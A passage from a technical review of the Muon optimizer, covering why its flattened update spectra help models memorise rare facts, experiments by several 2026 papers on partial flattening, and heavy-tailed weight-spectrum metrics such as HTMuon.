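Suppose training starts from $W = 0$. For question $k_i$, answer $j$ gets the score $z_j^\top W k_i$, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the optimizer minimizes the cross-entropy loss. If fact $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the data, the gradient is

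$$G = -\sum_i p_i\,(z_i - \bar z_i)\,k_i^\top,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average of all the values, weighted by the model's current probabilities for question $i$. With many facts, $\bar z_i$ is very short at first, which leaves a sum of outer products with strengths $p_i$. If the values are also perpendicular unit vectors, this sum is an SVD, and the gradient's singular values are the frequencies of the facts.

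A fact that appears 1,000 times less often than another therefore has a singular value 1,000 times smaller, and SGD strengthens it 1,000 times more slowly. Exact orthogonalization strengthens both equally. Five Newton-Schulz iterations fall somewhat short of this. Suppose the $i$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, as is roughly true of words. After Muon's normalization, its singular value is about $0.78/i$, which drops below the 0.0015 threshold at around the 520th fact. The 5,000th fact ends up roughly a tenth as strong as the most common ones, whereas under SGD it would be 1/5,000 as strong as the first.

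### Which matrices benefit from Muon

Earlier research on editing facts in language models found that the feed-forward matrices store most of them, and other work found that the attention-output matrix can act as an associative memory. Wang and colleagues add the value matrix to this group because its role is symmetric to that of the attention-output matrix. If Muon's advantage comes from storing facts, it should be largest in these matrices.

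To test this, they trained models with 160 million parameters on FineWeb for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss, ordinary feed-forward layers | Validation loss, gated feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| Feed-forward input | 3.717 | 3.792 |
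| Value, output and all feed-forward | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All attention and feed-forward | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Applying Muon to the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave about 94% of the full improvement in the ordinary model and 95% in the gated one. Applying it to the query and key matrices alone gave about 9% in both. The pattern was similar at 700 million parameters.

The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. The value and output matrices together have exactly as many parameters as the query and key matrices, but in the ordinary model the gain from using Muon on them was five times as large. Wang and colleagues also tried Muon on the feed-forward input or output matrices in only every other layer, which again matches the parameter count of the query and key matrices. The loss fell by 0.078 and 0.084, compared with 0.032 for the query and key matrices.

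The gains overlap a lot, however. Using Muon only on the value and output matrices lowered the ordinary model's loss by 0.160, using it only on the feed-forward input matrices lowered it by 0.207, and using it only on the feed-forward output matrices lowered it by 0.222. These gains add up to 0.589, but using Muon on all of these matrices at once lowered the loss by only 0.338. The experiment also shows where Muon helps but not why. The low stable rank of the activations entering the feed-forward output matrix, which Davis and Drusvyatskiy emphasize, could explain part of the pattern without reference to facts.

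### Biographies with power-law frequencies

A more direct test is to check whether Muon-trained models remember rare facts better. Wang and colleagues turned a dataset of invented biographies of over 200,000 people into questions about details such as birth dates, universities and employers. Their training set has 32,768 classes of facts, whose frequencies follow a power law. The most common class has 196,608 samples, while half of all classes have six each and together make up about 6% of the data.

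The table shows how often the models, again with 160 million parameters, got the first token of the answer right after 10,000 steps.

| Samples per class | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum | Muon on value, output and feed-forward | Muon on query and key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 89% | 29% | 100% | 94% |
| 6 | 98% | 26% | 13% | 95% | 29% |

All three optimizers quickly learned the most common classes. Muon and Adam then differed only on rare classes, where Muon's advantage came almost entirely from the matrices that supposedly store facts. With gated feed-forward layers, Muon reached 99% accuracy on the rarest classes, while Adam reached 24%.

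Muon's advantage is partly that it learns rare classes faster. After 5,000 steps, Muon had reached 96% on the classes with 24 samples and Adam only 30%, but Adam reached 89% by step 10,000. Adam might also catch up on the rarest classes with longer training.

Wang and colleagues then found that the gap in average accuracy shrank when the class frequencies were less skewed and almost disappeared when every class had the same number of samples. This is their best evidence that the frequency of facts matters, because token frequencies were still heavily skewed in the balanced dataset.

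On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Muon's lead in training loss likewise grew as tokens became rarer. But Muon and Adam did about equally well in another experiment, where a model had to infer a linear function from examples in its prompt. This task depends mostly on the query and key matrices. Some kinds of function were much rarer than others in training, and neither optimizer made much progress on the rare kinds.

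### One step on a one-layer memory

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem about the linear memory. It assumes that the keys and the values are each orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1) and that facts occur at only two frequencies, one common and one rare. Each optimizer takes a single step from $W=0$ without momentum, which reduces Adam to a sign step. The step is just long enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of $1-\epsilon$. The theorem then gives the probability of the worst-learned fact.

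For gradient descent the calculation is short. After a step with learning rate $\eta$, the correct answer to question $i$ scores $\eta p_i$ higher than every wrong answer. With $N$ facts, its probability is

$$\frac{e^{\eta p_i}}{e^{\eta p_i} + N - 1}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 facts and 200 of them make up 80% of the data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. Raising the probability of the common facts to 90% requires $e^{\eta p_i} = 8{,}991$. For the rare facts, the same step gives only $8{,}991^{1/16} \approx 1.77$, or a probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. In general, if $r$ is the ratio of the lower frequency to the higher one, the lowest probability for any fact is $O(\epsilon^{-r}N^{r-1})$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

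Muon gives every correct answer almost the same lead, so the worst fact reaches at least

$$1-\epsilon\left(1 + O\!\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)\right).$$

The small correction comes from the $\bar z_i$ term in the gradient. Wang and colleagues extended this result to many steps of Muon.

The outcome for the sign step depends on the coordinates. If every key and value lies on its own axis, the gradient is negative on the diagonal and positive everywhere else. The step then adds the same amount to each correct answer, however rare the fact, so learning is as balanced as with Muon. Wang and colleagues also constructed a case where each key and value spreads over three coordinates, which it shares with those of two other facts. The lowest probability of a correct answer is then $O(\epsilon^{-0.7}N^{-0.3})$. With about 1,000 facts and the best one at 90%, the worst is at most 32% by the formula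 in the proof. The exponents don't depend on the frequencies, so this imbalance comes from the choice of coordinates and not from rarity.

Wang and colleagues checked the assumption of orthonormal embeddings by measuring the angles between 3,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found averages near 90 degrees. This is weak support, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular on average. Small overlaps matter when there are many facts, because the interference adds up.

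### More facts than dimensions

At most $d$ vectors can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, so the theorem covers at most $d$ facts. Language models probably store far more by letting their vectors overlap, which is called superposition. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with random Gaussian keys and values. The frequency of the $i$-th most common fact is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, and a fact counts as recovered when its correct answer scores highest.

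Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$. After one SGD step, fact $i$ contributes about $i^{-\alpha}$ to its own score, while the most common facts contribute noise of about $1/\sqrt d$. SGD therefore recovers only the top $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ facts, those with $i^{-\alpha}$ above $1/\sqrt d$.

Muon's orthogonalization raises the gradient's typical singular value from about $d^{-\alpha}$ to about 1. This multiplies the contribution of a rare fact by about $d^{\alpha}$, while the noise stays at about $1/\sqrt d$. Fact $i$ is then recoverable if $(d/i)^{\alpha}$ exceeds $1/\sqrt d$, which holds for the top $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$ facts. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its examples use $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$.

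| | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recovered in one step | $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$, about 10 | $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$, about 10,000 |
| Batch size beyond which recovery stops improving | $\sqrt d$, about 32 | $d^{\alpha+1/2}$, about 1,000,000 |

Muon can therefore have a large advantage without orthogonality. But it no longer learns all facts equally, because beyond roughly the first $d$ facts, the strength of fact $i$ falls as $(d/i)^\alpha$. Muon's advantage also depends on large batches. A batch of $B$ examples regularly contains only about the $B^{1/\alpha}$ most common facts, which limits both optimizers equally when batches are small.

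Muon's advantage over SGD shrinks over time. SGD needs about $2\alpha$ steps to recover $d$ facts, while Muon recovers more than that in one step. After that, the number of recovered facts follows the same growth law for both, toward a maximum of about $d^2$. This part of the analysis assumes that learned facts contribute nothing to the gradient. In simulations, gradient descent caught up only with a rising learning rate that made training numerically unstable. The theory also assumes that the keys and values are spread equally in all directions. When Kim and colleagues spread the keys unevenly, Muon's one-step capacity, which had matched that of Newton's method, fell below it.

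This theory compares Muon with SGD and Newton's method, not with Adam. Kim and colleagues included AdamW in an experiment with two-layer transformers. When a trigger reappeared in a sequence, the model had to recall the token that had followed it earlier. They trained the models on token frequencies with varying degrees of skew and tested them on uniform ones. Muon and AdamW did about equally well after training on uniform data, but AdamW's accuracy fell much more sharply as the skew increased. Contrary to what the theory would suggest, Muon also needed smaller batches than the other two optimizers to reach near-perfect accuracy.

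### Long-tailed images

Recognizing a new example of a rare class is different from recalling a fact from the training data. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (Southworth, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of recognition on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which many species are rare. The paper tried two additions to the training recipe: "mixing", which blends pairs of images and softens their labels, and "augmentation", which randomly distorts or erases parts of an image. Averaging accuracy over species gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

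| Recipe | AdamW, all images | Muon, all images | AdamW, average over species | Muon, average over species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing and augmentation | 63.6% | 80.4% | 16.3% | 37.7% |
| Mixing only | 69.0% | 79.4% | 18.3% | 35.8% |
| Augmentation only | 71.0% | 76.2% | 28.9% | 33.6% |
| Neither | 66.7% | 73.9% | 25.5% | 31.5% |

Southworth and colleagues emphasize the 21.4-point gain in the last two columns of the first row. But mixing hurt AdamW badly, so this compares AdamW under its worst recipe with Muon under its best. When each optimizer uses its best recipe, Muon is still clearly better, by 8.8 points averaged over species and 9.4 points over all images, but its advantage in percentage points is no larger for rare species. Southworth and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for AdamW might exist.

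Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* that Muon improved accuracy less on rare classes than on the whole test set. They trained small vision transformers on a version of CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) with 450 images in the largest class and four in the smallest. Muon improved overall accuracy by 7.39 points but accuracy on the rare classes by only 2.08. This is a single artificial dataset, but the result makes sense if rare classes have too few examples for the model to generalize from, even if Muon helps it memorize them.

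### Robustness and transfer

A feature can also be rare because it belongs to only one class, even when all classes are equally common, like the features that distinguish a beagle from other dogs. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model this with a linear classifier in which each class has its own component and one it shares with related classes. All the related classes reinforce the shared component, so it has larger singular values in the gradient, and gradient descent learns it faster. Muon learns the two components more evenly. They proved that, in the limit of many classes, Muon separates the correct answer from its strongest competitor by a larger average margin than sign descent does at the same loss. The same is true compared with gradient descent, unless the loss is extremely small.

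The experiments cover a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and two GPT-2-style language models. On corrupted images and text with typing errors, Muon had the best average result for each of the four models, although SGD was slightly better for the convolutional network on blurred and digitally distorted images. In the last layer of the vision transformer, the margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD.

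Muon's features also transferred well. When Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained only a new linear classifier on top, Muon matched or beat the other optimizers on all four new datasets. Muon-trained language models also reached lower perplexity than Adam-trained ones after fine-tuning, even though both were fine-tuned with Adam.

The activations were also more spread out with Muon. Their effective rank (from squared values), averaged over layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam in the smaller language model. In the vision transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. These values are low compared with the networks' widths, so even with Muon the activations lie mostly along a few directions.

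Ruan and colleagues gave all optimizers the same training budget and tuned each learning rate separately, but they did not match the models on clean-data performance. Some of the robustness and transfer may therefore come from Muon having trained a better model.

### Are flat weights the cause?

In the one-layer memory with orthonormal embeddings, the singular values of $W$ are the strengths of the stored facts, so the spectrum is flat exactly when all facts are learned equally well. In a transformer, one can occur without the other. Muon also gave the query and key matrices of Wang and colleagues' models flatter spectra, but using it on those matrices barely improved the loss and raised accuracy on the rarest biographies only from 26% to 29%. A flatter spectrum is therefore not enough for better recall, though it could still help in the matrices that store facts.

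Muon could also learn rare facts sooner without producing a flatter final spectrum. In the deep linear networks of Vasudeva and colleagues, for example, Muon learns the weak components much earlier than gradient descent, but both end with the same weights.

Another possible reason Muon copes better with skewed data is that it can safely take larger steps. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) used synthetic text with adjustable imbalance to measure how sharply the loss curves along each optimizer's updates. More imbalance increased this sharpness for both optimizers, but more for Adam. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to change the spectrum of the weights without changing the update rule. NuMuon lowered the stable rank of the weights and lost much of Muon's advantage, but it can't separate them because it lowered the rank by changing the updates.

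Muon also amplifies weak directions that contain only noise. An example that appears once in a batch of $B$ contributes about $1/B$ to the gradient whether it is a rare fact or a mistake. The biography questions all have one correct answer, so there was nothing harmful to amplify, but web text contains many rare strings that aren't worth learning. If noise dominates the gradient, Xie's result implies that Muon's average step is proportional to the true gradient, so common facts are again learned faster than rare ones, as they are under SGD.

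## How much flattening of the update is needed

Muon may amplify noise as well as rare facts, so making all singular values of an update equal could flatten it more than training needs. In 2026, several papers tested this by keeping the momentum's singular vectors and changing only its singular values. The answer affects what future weights will look like, because developers may come to prefer updates with steeper or even inverted spectra.

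Small differences between the update's singular values do no harm. In *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*, Huang (2026) trained GPT-2 Small with an exact SVD at every step, which makes the singular values equal, and reached a loss of 3.281. The usual five Newton-Schulz iterations, which make them only roughly equal, reached 3.282. A single iteration, which reduces a hundredfold difference between singular values only to about twentyfold, gave 3.373.

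### Powers between SGD and Muon

If the momentum has the SVD $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, one can raise all its singular values to a power $p$:

$$U\Sigma^pV^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i^p\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

SGD with momentum has $p = 1$ and Muon has $p = 0$. Powers between 0 and 1 partially flatten the spectrum, and negative powers reverse it, so the smallest singular values become the largest.

| $p$ | Singular values of the update for momentum (1, 0.1, 0.01) |
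|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1, 0.01) |
| 1/2 | (1, 0.32, 0.1) |
| 1/4 | (1, 0.56, 0.32) |
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| −1/2 | (1, 3.2, 10) |

*Muon$^p$* justifies the powers between 0 and 1 in the same way as Muon. Each power $p$ gives the steepest-descent step under a limit on the update's Schatten norm, $(\sum_i\sigma_i^q)^{1/q}$, with $q = 1 + 1/p$. For $p = 1$ this is the Frobenius norm, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the spectral norm. The steepest-descent argument therefore gives no reason to prefer Muon to the other members of the family.

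In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four powers on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They applied each power to the momentum and, separately, to Adam's update, which gave eight optimizers. They tuned the learning rate of the weight matrices separately for each optimizer and used no weight decay. The table shows the best validation losses they reported.

| $p$ | Applied to momentum | Applied to Adam's update |
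|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.092 (SGD) | 2.871 (Adam) |
| 1/2 | 2.895 | 2.870 |
| 1/4 | 2.876 | 2.872 |
| 0 | 2.887 (Muon) | 2.879 |

Taking the square root of the update's singular values was enough to close 96% of the gap between SGD and Muon. But Muon was much easier to tune. Its loss varied by only 0.004 as the learning rate rose from 0.003 to 0.01, while the square-root version did best at 0.2 and diverged at 0.3.

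The other differences are too small to rank the powers. Adam's loss was 2.889, 2.871 and 2.882 at learning rates of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.006. This uneven pattern suggests that chance alone could produce differences of about 0.01.

Adam did slightly better than Muon here, unlike in most comparisons. Qi and colleagues attribute this mainly to tuning Adam's learning rate for matrices separately and leaving out weight decay and stabilizing techniques. Training length may also matter, since their runs covered about 98 billion tokens, which is extremely long for a model of this size and gives an early lead more time to disappear.

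### Keeping only the strongest directions

In *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) removed the weak directions from the update. They trained models with 77 to 354 million parameters, using an exact SVD of the momentum to set the top singular values to one and the rest to zero.

| Directions kept | Result compared with full Muon |
|---|---|
| Top 90% | Practically the same |
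| Top 50% | Slightly worse |
| Top 25% | About 10–20% less token-efficient |
| Top 10% | About 50% less token-efficient |

The weakest half of the directions therefore contributes little, but the strongest 10% alone aren't enough to match full Muon. Muon's fast start doesn't explain the gap. When Magakyan and colleagues ran full Muon for the first 125 or 250 steps and then switched to the strongest 10%, the result was still much worse than with full Muon throughout.

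Large models may get truncated updates by accident, because five Newton-Schulz iterations leave very small singular values small. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the normalized singular values of the momentum shrank with model size, slowly in most layers but quickly in some matrices of the last layer. Extrapolating to 300 billion parameters, Magakyan and colleagues predict a median of about 0.00005 for the last attention-output matrix. Five iterations would raise this to only about 0.025, so the update would hardly change the matrix along half of its directions.

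### Flattening only the top or only the rest

Goyal and Ramkumar set only the momentum's singular values above or below a threshold to one and left the others unchanged. In their language model, all the singular values were originally far below one, so the weights barely moved along the directions whose values were left unchanged.

| Threshold | Loss, only values above it flattened | Loss, only values below it flattened |
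|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3.875 | 3.309 |
| 0.001 | 3.714 | 3.409 |
| 0.0004 | 3.573 | 3.633 |
| 0.0002 | 3.486 | 3.739 |
| 0.0001 | 3.425 | 3.772 |

Muon reached a loss of 3.280, and AdamW with learning-rate warmup reached 3.396. Flattening all but the few strongest directions of each matrix came within 0.03 of Muon, although the flattened directions made up at most 13% of the momentum's squared Frobenius norm. Flattening only the strongest directions was worse than AdamW, even when they made up 96% of the squared norm.

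The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of flattening only the top. The threshold was the same for all matrices, so when it was high, some deeper layers had no singular values above it and practically stopped training. Truncating every matrix to the same fraction, as Magakyan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The versions that flattened only the update's smaller singular values kept the weights' effective rank about as high as Muon did, even when their loss was worse than AdamW's. AdamW greatly reduced the rank but still reached a lower loss than nearly all the partial versions.

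In a small image network, where many of the momentum's singular values were above one, flattening the largest ones meant shrinking them. With a high threshold, accuracy fell toward SGD's, but the trained weights still had much flatter spectra than SGD's. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that shrinking the strongest directions keeps the weights' spectra flat but isn't what lowers the loss. In the language model, the loss fell when the optimizer amplified the weaker directions.

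### Inverted and random singular values

Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, make the strongest case against equal singular values. Their optimizer Freon extends the power family below zero:

$$(GG^\top)^{-c}G = U\Sigma^{1-2c}V^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-2c.$$

On GPT-2, Freon did best with $c$ around 2/3, or $p = -1/3$, where it closely matched Muon. At this setting, Freon moves the weights further along weak directions than along strong ones.

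A step that has larger singular values where the gradient has smaller ones can't be steepest descent under any norm of the singular values. Suppose the gradient has singular values 3 and 1, and the step has 1 and 2 along the same directions. To first order, the loss falls by $3\times1 + 1\times2 = 5$. Swapping the step's two values leaves its norm unchanged but makes the loss fall by 7, so the original step isn't the steepest.

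Their other optimizer, Kaon, replaces the singular values with noise. Shumaylov and colleagues first used random numbers, then found a cheaper method that applies

$$x \mapsto 4.1\,x\,(1-x^2)^2$$

to each singular value five times and divides the result by 1.175. This map is chaotic. Singular values of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 become 0.13, 0.35 and 0.02. Kaon nevertheless closely matched Muon's loss, with learning rates tuned for each optimizer. All its singular values stay positive, so to first order a small step still lowers the loss on the current batch.

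Kaon shows that individual updates don't need to be flat, but like Muon, it gives weak directions steps of the same typical size as strong ones. It does this by multiplying very small singular values by almost 1,000. The randomness also largely averages out. If a direction persists for 1,000 steps and each step gets an independent random factor between 0 and 1, the factors add up to about 500, give or take 9. Kaon may therefore produce nearly the same weights as Muon would with a smaller learning rate.

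A third optimizer, TruncatedSGD, removes up to 10% of the largest singular values and leaves the relative sizes of the others unchanged. It did better than SGD but worse than Muon. Matching Muon therefore also requires shrinking the differences among the remaining singular values.

### Explanations based on step size

*Muon is Not That Special* attributes Muon's advantage to its nearly constant best step size. Shumaylov and colleagues used the regression model of Davis and Drusvyatskiy and gave each method its best step size at every step. Gradient descent then reduced the loss more than spectral descent, but its best step size fluctuated wildly. For a square, orthogonal update $O$ and layer inputs $A$, $\|OA\|_F = \|A\|_F$ whatever the gradient is, so the curvature along the update hardly changes. One learning rate therefore works throughout, as long as the step is also proportional to the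 gradient's nuclear norm.

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs*, also start from step size but credit the flattening itself. If $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss, a step $-\eta\Delta$ changes the loss by at most

$$-\eta\langle G,\Delta\rangle + \frac{\lambda\eta^2}{2}\|\Delta\|_F^2.$$

For SGD, $\Delta = G$, and the loss is certain to fall if $\eta < 2/\lambda$. For Muon, $\Delta$ has $m$ singular values equal to one, and the limit on $\eta$ is $2\bar\sigma/\lambda$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value of the gradient.

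But these two learning rates have different units. At its limit, SGD moves the weights by $2\sigma_i/\lambda$ along direction $i$, while Muon moves them by $2\bar\sigma/\lambda$ along every direction. Muon's steps are longer only along directions where the gradient is weaker than average, and their Frobenius norm is never larger than that of SGD's steps. The same problem affects the experiment on small images, in which SGD diverged at learning rates at which Muon remained stable.

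A second result in the same paper assumes that the loss curves most sharply along the gradient's strongest directions, with curvature proportional to $\sigma_i^2$. An update with power $p$ then faces an effective spread in curvature, apart from a factor that depends on the layer's inputs, of

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_m}\right)^{1+p}.$$

Muon reduces the exponent from 2 to 1, which explains why it would converge faster than SGD. But $p = -1$ would reduce it to 0, so in this model an inverted spectrum is better than a flat one. Shumaylov and colleagues found that $p = -1$ gave the largest decrease in loss on a single batch in every layer of GPT-2. Over the whole dataset, however, the best power varied so much from batch to batch that their attempts to adjust it during training failed.

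### The best step along each direction

Wu and colleagues measured the curvature instead of assuming it. At checkpoints of a 64-million-parameter model trained with Muon, they took one singular direction at a time from the momentum of all 72 matrices. They then estimated the step along it that would most reduce the loss on batches that had not contributed to the momentum:

$$\eta_d^* = -\frac{g^\top\Delta_d}{\Delta_d^\top H\Delta_d}.$$

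Here $\Delta_d$ combines the $d$-th directions of all the matrices, $g$ is the gradient on the other batches, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

The best step along the strongest direction was about the size Muon took. It was about five times as large for the second direction, and beyond roughly the 32nd of 512 directions it leveled off at several times its size for the strongest. This pattern developed over a few hundred training steps and then remained stable. It also appeared in a larger model and under AdamW.

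On this basis, Muon ranks above Adam, and Adam above SGD. SGD takes its longest steps in the directions where steps need to be shortest. Compared with SGD, Adam makes the weaker directions about ten times larger relative to the strongest, but the strongest still dominates. Muon takes equal steps in all directions, but its steps are still too short in most of them.

Wu and colleagues used the measurements to design an optimizer, SAMuon. It leaves the strongest direction at Muon's scale and gradually raises the others to a common, higher level. Across models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters, it reached Muon's final loss with 13–24% fewer tokens. A simpler version that holds back only the strongest direction saved 13–22%, so the exact scaling of the other directions matters little.

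They tuned Muon's learning rate too, so the gain doesn't come just from taking larger steps overall. But they ran each configuration only once, and the savings fell from 20–24% at 124 million parameters to 13–16% at 1 billion. They tuned SAMuon only at the smallest size, which may explain some of the decline.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Kaon's success is compatible with SAMuon's. On average, Kaon and Muon both treat the strongest direction like the others, so neither gets the benefit of taking a smaller step along it. The truncation results also fit. Two directions can have the same best step size even if one lowers the loss much less, because its slope and curvature are both small. Leaving out the weakest half of the directions then has little effect on the loss.

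The disagreement is about noise. Qi and colleagues suggest that full flattening amplifies directions that are mostly noise, especially late in training. But when Wu and colleagues tested directions on separate batches, the loss didn't fall along the direction or the curvature wasn't positive in only 0.52% of measurements, which they discarded. Testing on the batch that produced the gradient would have made much larger steps along the weakest directions look safe, so part of the apparent benefit of such steps on that batch comes from refitting it.

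Both could be right in their own settings. Wu and colleagues measured the first 3,500 steps of training a small model, while Qi and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps with smaller batches than SAMuon's. Xie found that noise grows relative to the gradient during training, which would make weak directions less useful in the longer runs. SAMuon's savings also generally increased with batch size, as one would expect if noise makes the weak directions less reliable.

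These alternatives would probably affect the weights differently. SAMuon shrinks the strongest direction of the update relative to the others, which should make weight spectra at least as flat as Muon's, based on Goyal and Ramkumar's findings. Truncated updates and positive powers such as $p = 1/4$ should make the spectra more concentrated than Muon's, even where the loss is almost the same.

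## Heavy-tailed quality metrics across optimizers

If different optimizers can reach nearly the same loss with flatter or more concentrated weights, it would help to know which kind of spectrum a good model should have. According to heavy-tailed self-regularization theory, it should be heavy-tailed, meaning that a layer's largest squared singular values follow a power law. This counts against Muon. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney introduced the theory in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They argue that a layer's spectrum starts out random, then develops a few outliers, and becomes heavy-tailed in the best modern networks. They treat the exponent of the power law, α, which can be calculated from the weights without any test data, as a sign of how well training has gone.

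### Fitting the exponent

Let $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$ be the squared singular values of a layer. The theory assumes that, above some cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$, their density falls as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a lower α means a heavier tail. Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher fits α in four steps:

1. Compute all the $\lambda_i$.
2. Choose a cutoff and keep the $n$ values that are at least as large.
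3. Calculate the maximum-likelihood estimate
$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs and keep the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data.

Researchers often average α over layers. According to *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026), the best layers have α close to 2. *SETOL* (2025), a mathematical extension of the theory, also treats layers with α above 2 as underfit and those with α below 2 as overfit. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) treats layers with α above 6 as random.

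Martin's argument for 2 starts from how much each part of the tail adds to the squared Frobenius norm. The values between $\Lambda$ and $2\Lambda$ add an amount proportional to

$$\int_\Lambda^{2\Lambda} \lambda\cdot\lambda^{-\alpha}\,d\lambda \;\propto\; \Lambda^{2-\alpha}.$$

At α = 2, the contribution of the values between $\Lambda$ and $2\Lambda$ does not depend on $\Lambda$, so the values between 10 and 20 contribute as much as those between 1 and 2. When α is below 2, the few largest values dominate. This makes α = 2 a natural boundary, but Martin's evidence that the best layers lie there is empirical.

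### How the cutoff changes the result

If the tail isn't really a power law, the estimate depends heavily on the cutoff. A large square matrix of random Gaussian numbers has no power-law tail at all, but the formula still gives an exponent:

| Cutoff, as a multiple of the average $\lambda$ | Share of values kept | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 6% | 9.4 |

With a low enough cutoff, a power-law fit gives an untrained matrix a nearly ideal α. The theory defines no exponent for random-looking spectra, so one should check that a power law fits before interpreting α. This matters for Muon because some Muon-trained matrices, such as the Mamba projections that Battalov and colleagues measured, have nearly the same effective rank as random ones.

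Outliers also have a large effect on the estimate of α. If a tail of 20 values gives α = 3, adding one value 100 times the cutoff lowers the estimate to 2.4. Even without outliers, the standard error is about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt n$, or 0.45 in this example.

A fitted α of 2 doesn't guarantee a clean power law either. Martin used SGD to train small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At the highest learning rate, the first layer had an average α of 2.004 over five runs. Martin then divided the tail into four bands that would contribute equally to the squared Frobenius norm under a clean power law with α = 2. The top band contributed 2.8 times as much as the second.

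### Why a flatter spectrum gets a higher α

Suppose the singular values themselves follow a power law, $\sigma_k = \sigma_1 k^{-s}$, so that a larger $s$ means a steeper spectrum. Then $\lambda_k = \lambda_1 k^{-2s}$. The number of squared singular values above a given $\lambda$ is the $k$ at which $\lambda_k = \lambda$, which is

$$k = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_1}\right)^{-1/(2s)}.$$

The density is the rate at which this count falls as $\lambda$ increases, so it is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/(2s)-1}$. Therefore

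$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{2s}.$$

For $s = 0.5$ this gives α = 1 + 1/1 = 2, and for $s = 0.25$ it gives α = 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. The table adds a flatter case and shows the stable rank of a matrix with 1,000 such singular values.

| $s$ | α | 100th singular value relative to the first | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 32% | 62 |
| 0.125 | 5 | 56% | 236 |

As $s$ approaches zero, α goes to infinity. This derivation doesn't use the model's loss, so of two equally good models with α of at least 2, the one with the flatter tail always gets the worse score. But α depends only on the values above the cutoff, so an optimizer that evens out the rest of the spectrum could raise the SVD entropy without changing α.

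### HTMuon

In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the theory to argue that Muon's flat updates limit how good a model can become. They trained Llama models with 60 and 135 million parameters on C4, a web text dataset. The average α was higher under Muon than under COSMOS, a related optimizer that rescales the leading directions much as Adam does and orthogonalizes the rest. COSMOS also had lower perplexity, but only by 0.18 and 0.08. Elsewhere, they suggest that improvements over Muon of about 0.2 or more are non-negligible.

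Their correction, HTMuon, raises the momentum's singular values to the power 0.125, which puts it between Muon and SGD but much closer to Muon. Two singular values that differ by a factor of 100 in the momentum differ by a factor of 1.8 in the update. If the momentum's singular values fall as $k^{-0.5}$, the update's fall as $k^{-0.0625}$, which corresponds to α = 9. The update's spectrum is therefore still quite flat, but in most layers the trained weights had a lower α than under Muon. The table shows perplexity on C4.

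| | 60M | 135M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32.21 | 23.01 | 17.11 | 15.22 |
| AdamW | 31.85 | 23.33 | 16.96 | 15.11 |
| COSMOS | 28.62 | 22.15 | – | – |
| Muon | 28.80 | 22.23 | 16.81 | 14.33 |
| HTMuon | 27.88 | 21.25 | 16.79 | 14.17 |

HTMuon improved on Muon's perplexity by almost a point in the two small models but by only 0.02 and 0.16 in the larger ones. To save time, the largest model used HTMuon at every fifth step and Muon at the others. Tuning may explain part of this pattern. In both small models, Muon did best at the lowest learning rate that Pang and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have been better. At 350 million parameters, they did try a rate below Muon's best, and there HTMuon's advantage almost disappeared. But Muon's perplexity at 60 million parameters changed by less than 0.2 between learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03, so better tuning probably wouldn't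 have closed the whole gap.

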